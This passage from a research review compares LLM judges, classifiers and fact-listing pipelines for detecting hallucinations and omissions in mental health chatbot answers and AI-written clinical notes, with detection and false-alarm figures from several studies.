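| 17 scores and a classifier | 67% | 20% | 0.717 |
| Text statistics and a classifier | 64% | 29% | 0.661 |
| One probability from Llama 3.3 (2024), text statistics and a classifier | 66% | 15% | 0.727 |
| Scores from three 2025 models and a classifier | 72% | 24% | 0.729 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 17% | 13% | 0.265 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) as judge | 9% | 0% | 0.169 |
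| *Flagging every answer (calculated)* | 100% | 100% | 0.667 |

The judge missed 91% of the hallucinations even at the most sensitive cut-off the researchers tried. SAC3, which also checks whether a model's answers stay consistent when the question is rephrased, caught none. Consistency checks work poorly for some of the errors in this dataset. For example, a chatbot that habitually claims to be a therapist will repeat that false claim each time.

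### What the classifier contributes

The detector in the second row of the table uses no language model, only 29 simple measurements of the text, such as its length, its punctuation and the number of hedging words. It catches almost as many hallucinations as the full detector, which complicates the case for expert-designed scores. Hussain and colleagues take the remaining difference in F1 as confirmation that their clinical scores improve detection, but with only 87 hallucinations the difference could be due to chance.

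In the third row, Llama 3.3 gave a single probability that the answer contained a hallucination, and a classifier combined it with basic statistics such as the answer's length. This did as well as the 17 scores. In the fourth row, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored the answers on six qualities. A classifier trained on those scores reached an F1 of 0.729, while a majority vote of the same three models reached 0.370. These successful detectors were all trained on labelled answers, which lets a classifier learn how a model's scores relate to the labels in this dataset. That is a reason to build labelled datasets, but it isn't evidence that the scores must come from clinical expertise.

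The judge also does better in the researchers' own tests of individual scores than they acknowledge. They point out that the score for made-up names reaches an F1 of 0.581 alone, compared with 0.484 for the judge's hallucination score. But the judge does better on AUROC, which does not depend on a cut-off. It reaches 0.644, while the score for made-up names is close to chance at 0.519. Removing the judge's two scores from the full detector also reduced performance more than removing any other score. The judge's scores evidently contained some information about which answers were faulty, but they were too low to be useful with any fixed cut-off.

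The evidence that structure helps is weaker for omissions. The best version of the detector reached an F1 of 0.637, catching 63% of omissions and wrongly flagging about 32% of complete answers. GPT-4o-mini as a judge caught 67% of omissions but wrongly flagged 57% of complete answers. GPT-5, from 2025, reached an F1 of 0.678 on a balanced set of 248 answers with no examples in its prompt, and 0.700 with two. A classifier using GPT-5's scores reached 0.663 with no examples and 0.609 with two.

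None of these F1 scores is impressive, because flagging every answer would score 0.667. The paper doesn't report precision or recall for GPT-5 in this experiment, so GPT-5 may have reached 0.700 partly by flagging many answers that had no omission. Still, the experiment doesn't support the claim that GPT-5 needs the extra structure to detect omissions. GPT-5's much lower F1 of 0.36 in the paper's main results comes from a different test set, in which only about 18% of answers seem to have had an omission.

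Examples helped GPT-5 detect hallucinations too. On another balanced set, which had 486 answers, its F1 rose from 0.230 with no examples to 0.516 with eight. The score more than doubled without any training, though Hussain and colleagues call the improvement limited.

Their method looks best on the public Kaggle dataset, where it caught 82% of hallucinations with a false-alarm rate of about 12%, while GPT-4o-mini caught 1.6%. The paper gives no result for text statistics on this dataset, so it is unclear how much of this success comes from surface features. It describes training and testing within each dataset, but a service considering the detector would need to know how well it works on a chatbot it wasn't trained on.

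### Lenient judges of counselling answers

Li and colleagues tested nine LLM judges on the counselling answers that 100 mental health professionals had rated for CounselBench. The judges received the same criteria as the professionals, but most gave higher scores. They often rated factual consistency as perfect or nearly perfect, and all gave the best possible toxicity rating, even to answers that professionals had found harmful or dismissive.

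In the more useful, sentence-level test, Li and colleagues had each judge extract passages that were toxic, factually wrong or unauthorised medical advice, and compared them with the sentences that at least two professionals had flagged for the same problems. Most judges found none of the toxic or wrong sentences, and some found a little of the medical advice. Adding a classifier could correct for generous scores, but not for missed sentences.

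The researchers also report that every judge preferred Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers to GPT-4's, whereas the professionals rated GPT-4's higher. The professionals gave GPT-4 an average of 3.28 out of 5 and Gemini 3.26, so this disagreement means very little.

Eight language models judged answers to questions that professionals had written to provoke failures, using a definition and an example of each failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, had the highest F1, at 0.50, and GPT-5 had 0.49. About 26% of the answers contained the failure in question, so flagging every answer would have given an F1 of about 0.42. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the highest accuracy, 74%, but never flagging anything would have given the same accuracy. Several of these failures, such as apathy, are matters of tone, so this test measures hallucination detection less directly than the sentence test does.

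Badawi and colleagues found the same leniency in four judges from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges rated empathy 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the human experts did on a five-point scale. They ranked the nine chatbots much as the experts did on quality of guidance, with consistency of 0.85 to 0.95 (1 is perfect), but consistency on safety was only 0.26 to 0.69. This is partly because the experts gave every chatbot an average safety score of at least 4.46 out of 5, which left few differences to rank. Choosing a chatbot by these judges' safety scores would still be risky.

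Bentley reports a much better result. In simulated conversations with users who might be at risk of suicide, an LLM judge agreed with the clinicians' majority rating with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81, compared with 0.77 among the clinicians themselves. The ratings were also stable across four judges from 2024 and 2025. A majority rating from three clinicians contains fewer mistakes than any one person's ratings and is therefore easier to agree with, so the higher alpha does not show that the judge is better than a clinician.

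The judge's instructions probably explain some of the difference from CounselBench. Bentley gave the judge the clinicians' own form, which has 30 defined items, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one direct question about suicidal thoughts and whether it gave specific crisis resources. Leaving out either could be an omission, but the form listed both, so the judge did not have to think of them itself. CounselBench's criteria are broader, and its judges had to decide for themselves what a safe answer to each question would be. The two studies also differ in their topics and conversations, so the comparison does not prove this explanation.

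### Present and absent facts in clinical notes

Fox and colleagues compared how well a judge detects false statements and missing ones. For each pair of notes in OmissionBench, the judge reads the consultation transcript and scores the clean note and the faulty one separately. The main measure is the share of pairs in which the faulty note scores lower, with ties counted as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

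The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (2026), with reasoning switched off, to build eight judges that differed in three ways. Each judge checked either faithfulness alone or both faithfulness and completeness, gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and ran either once or eight times with the answers combined. The eight judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

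Four of those designs had no instruction to look for missing information, so their near-chance results on omissions are no surprise. The other four are a fairer test:

| Judge of faithfulness and completeness | Pairs, added or altered | Pairs, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, asked once | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Yes or no, asked eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
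| Score, asked once | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Score, asked eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The last two columns matter more in practice, because a hospital has one note and no clean copy to compare it with. The yes-or-no judges flagged nearly a third of perfect notes, and the scoring judges hardly flagged anything. None of the four could detect notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate a hospital would accept.

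The best design detected critical omissions somewhat better than peripheral ones (0.68 versus 0.57). It did no better than chance when the note restated the missing fact elsewhere.

Fox and colleagues also tested the detection of false content, where their results were stronger, on clinical texts in which physicians had labelled wrong statements. The best design scored 0.83, so its ability was not limited to detecting errors the team had created. They have no equivalent test for omissions, though they cite other studies that found similar performance gaps. DeLucia and colleagues, who studied medical chatbot answers, found that LLM judges were no better than chance, or only slightly better, at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. Changing the judges' instructions affected how often they flagged answers more than how accurately they did so.

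One mental health study, by Hussain and colleagues, seems to contradict this. In it, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of about 0.60 for omissions and 0.17 for hallucinations. Fox and colleagues attribute the difference to the task and to the use of F1, and the published figures support the second explanation. On balanced sets, the model's accuracy was 54.7% for omissions and 54.6% for hallucinations, hardly better than chance. It flagged most answers as incomplete and almost none as false, and frequent flagging raises F1 when half the answers are positive.

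### Changes to the prompt that did not help

Combining the three choices in the best way raised the score on omissions from 0.50 to 0.63, but did not give useful detection on single notes. Fox and colleagues then changed the judge's instructions. The version used in their company's products includes the line "Omissions are NOT errors". With that line, the judge flagged 16.4% of the notes that had an omission, and deleting it lowered the figure to 13.1%. Replacing the line with an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised detection to 25.6%. This did not increase false alarms, but their rate was 12.1% with all three wordings, above the 10% limit that the researchers had set for a usable detector.

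They also used GEPA, a program that runs a prompt on training examples, examines the mistakes and rewrites the prompt. In one search, the new prompt ordered 5.2 percentage points more of the pairs correctly than the original on the 20 consultations used to choose it, but 2.3 points fewer on 47 new consultations. Hussain and colleagues had slightly more success with another optimiser, which raised F1 for hallucinations from 0.400 to 0.453.

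The proposed explanation for these failures is that an omission leaves no statement in the note for the judge to check. The judge can look for false content by comparing each statement with the transcript, but to find omissions it must first identify each fact that might be missing. Rewording or repeating the question does not supply those facts.

### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues therefore split the task into steps:

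1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance.
3. The judge looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent. A further check reconsiders the absent ones.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

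This pipeline flagged 24.6% of the 293 notes with an omission and 2.7% of the 112 clean ones. For critical omissions, detection was 39.7%.

The other method that worked came from an early GEPA search. The winning prompt told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and check them one by one in a single call. It did badly at first because the judge wasn't allowed enough reasoning to carry out these steps. The researchers then allowed extensive reasoning and flagged every note that scored below a perfect 10 in at least two of three runs. With these changes, the method detected 36.9% of notes with an omission and 58.9% of the critical omissions, at a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

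The single call costs about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. However, it returns only a number, so a clinician has to reread the whole note to find out what is wrong, whereas the pipeline identifies the missing fact. Both methods miss most omissions, especially when the note restates the missing fact elsewhere. Of 57 such omissions, the pipeline caught none and the single call caught four.

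The pipeline's advantage over the plain judges may come partly from better models, since its list came from Claude Opus 5 and its audit from GPT-5.5, both newer than GPT-5.4. A cruder method mostly addresses this concern. It used GPT-5.4 to list about 62 facts per consultation and check them, and the share of facts covered put 82% of omission pairs in the right order. At its original setting, this method was useless as a detector because it flagged any note that did not cover every listed fact, including 98.7% of clean notes. With a better cut-off, it found 20.9% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 10.0%.

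The pipeline's list of facts helps more when the judge gives a separate verdict on each one. When Fox and colleagues added the list to a plain judge's prompt but still asked for one overall score, the result on omission pairs rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79.

Detection also depends on how the verdicts are combined into a flag. Clean notes covered 95.3% of their facts on average and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, a small gap because one missing fact in 38 hardly changes the share covered. In one test, at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a cut-off on that share found 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts found 20.6% from the same verdicts.

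The pipeline is poor at finding added facts because it checks for missing ones, and a false statement does not reduce coverage. In a small test with ten invented additions, it usually scored the faulty note higher than the clean one. *CARE* (Bedi and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking medical summaries, uses separate detectors for hallucinations and omissions, and Fox and colleagues recommend running a faithfulness judge beside their pipeline. However, the single call put 98% of the pairs with added or altered content in the right order, so one detector can sometimes find both kinds of error.

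### A different judge and more reasoning

Whether a plain judge can detect omissions depends heavily on the model. Fox and colleagues gave the same prompt, which asks for a single completeness score, to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, also from 2026. It flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and 2.1% of clean ones, compared with 4.7% and 5.7% for GPT-5.4. Gemini's results were fairly close to the pipeline's 24.6% and 2.7%.

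Flagging every note that scored below 10 raised Gemini's detection of omissions to 44.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 9.6%. The researchers give this result little weight because it depends on the judge giving clean notes exactly 10 and might not hold elsewhere. But the single-call method they recommend, an optimised prompt for GPT-5.4, depends on the same thing. Its individual runs detected 38.6% to 41.0% of omissions at false-alarm rates between 6.2% and 9.8%, which is about as well as Gemini did with a plain question.

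Checking fact by fact also raised Gemini's score on omissions, from 0.67 to about 0.80 on a smaller set of pairs. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the rule about critical facts detected 22.1% of omissions, compared with 16.5% for the plain judge. The gain is useful but much smaller than GPT-5.4's.

Some of Gemini's advantage may come from reasoning, which users cannot switch off. When GPT-5.4 could reason at length, its plain completeness judge improved from 0.57 to 0.67 on omission pairs. This closed about half the gap to the pipeline and matched the optimised prompt with the same reasoning allowance. Fox and colleagues did not test whether the plain prompt would also give clean notes a perfect 10 under these conditions. If it did, the instruction to list the facts might add nothing for a judge that can reason at length.

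More reasoning barely helped a carefully written prompt with eight worked examples (0.64 to 0.65). It also improved the detection of added content, so omissions remained harder to detect. Still, the effect of reasoning limits the main claim, that judges were close to chance on omissions. That result comes from GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off, a setting the researchers chose to match the budgets of deployed systems.

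A strong plain judge may already be enough to detect hallucinations in some settings. In the HalluPeer study, Claude Opus 4.7, another 2026 model, found most of the real errors in peer reviews with hardly any false alarms. The mental health judges that did so badly were older, but Claude could also check each claim against the paper under review, whereas a counselling answer usually has no such source.

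### Thresholds that failed on real notes

Fox and colleagues then ran three of their detectors on notes from three commercial AI scribes, without changing any settings. The consultations were acted or simulated, but the scribes had made the errors themselves. A panel of language models had confirmed an omission in 87 of the notes and found nothing wrong in the other 174.

| Detector | Constructed notes: detection | Constructed notes: false alarms | Real notes: detection | Real notes: false alarms |
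|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plain judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline with the rule about critical facts | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single call that lists and checks | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Detection rose for all three methods, but the false-alarm rates of the better two rose seven- or eightfold. The pipeline found an average of 2.0 facts missing from each real note, compared with 1.1 from each constructed one. Real notes leave out more, and the constructed clean notes were unusually complete because the researchers had repaired them.

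The panel may have missed omissions in notes it passed, so some of these apparent false alarms are probably correct, and the rates are upper limits. They are still a reason for caution when setting a cut-off on constructed examples, especially because the single call's false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% depending on which scribe wrote the note.

The single call did much better with a new cut-off. When it flagged only notes that scored below 8, it detected 32.2% of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. If 15% of notes had an omission, as in the larger collection these came from, about half of its flags would be right. The researchers chose that cut-off on the same notes they used to test it, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. They did not adjust the pipeline in the same way. The pipeline flagged 45 notes with a confirmed omission, and for 34 of them it seemed to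 identify the same missing fact as the panel. However, the researchers matched the two descriptions by shared wording and did not check them by hand.

### What human reviewers catch

A detector that finds a third of omissions misses most of them, but human reviewers also miss many. Fox and colleagues collected figures on human reviewers from other studies. The study closest to chatbot answers is *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025), in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, some of which contained planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors.

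Clinicians in the CARE study, who had the source document beside them, found 50.4% of omissions. In another study, twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of missing words in radiology reports, though individual rates ranged from 42% to 92%. Missing words are easier to catch because readers can often tell from the sentence that something is missing.

These figures can't be used to rank people against the detectors, because the texts and errors differ and Fox and colleagues do not report the reviewers' false-alarm rates. But the physicians in the messaging study were not notably worse at catching omissions than other errors, which suggests that the plain judges' large gap is specific to those judges rather than common to all reviewing. The physicians' results also mean that having a busy clinician review every draft is not a reliable safeguard, and that a single expert's reading is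 a weak basis for a label.

### Using a list to check chatbot answers

Most chatbot answers have no transcript to draw facts from, so the list of facts would have to come from a checklist of required points. Bentley's results suggest that a judge can apply such a checklist to chatbot conversations about suicide risk, where clinicians already agree on much of what a safe reply contains.

The method might even work better with short lists. Omitting one of 38 facts lowers a note's coverage by less than three percentage points, but omitting one of five checklist points lowers an answer's coverage by 20. Short answers also leave less room for the restatements that caused every detector using GPT-5.4 to fail. However, a checklist, unlike a transcript of what was said, depends on experts having foreseen what the particular user would need.
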